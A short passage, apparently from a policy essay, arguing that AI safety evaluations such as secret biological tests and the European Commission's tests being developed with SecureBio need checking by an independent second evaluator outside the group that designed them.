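Secret tests are harder to check because the second team would need clearance or a technical arrangement such as a secure enclave. Another national laboratory could find honest mistakes, but it would face the same political pressure as the first laboratory.

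An evaluator shouldn't validate a test it helped design. SecureBio, for example, is helping to develop the European Commission's biological tests. It could explain them to a second evaluator and correct misunderstandings, but the Commission should ask a group outside the consortium developing them to judge whether they work.
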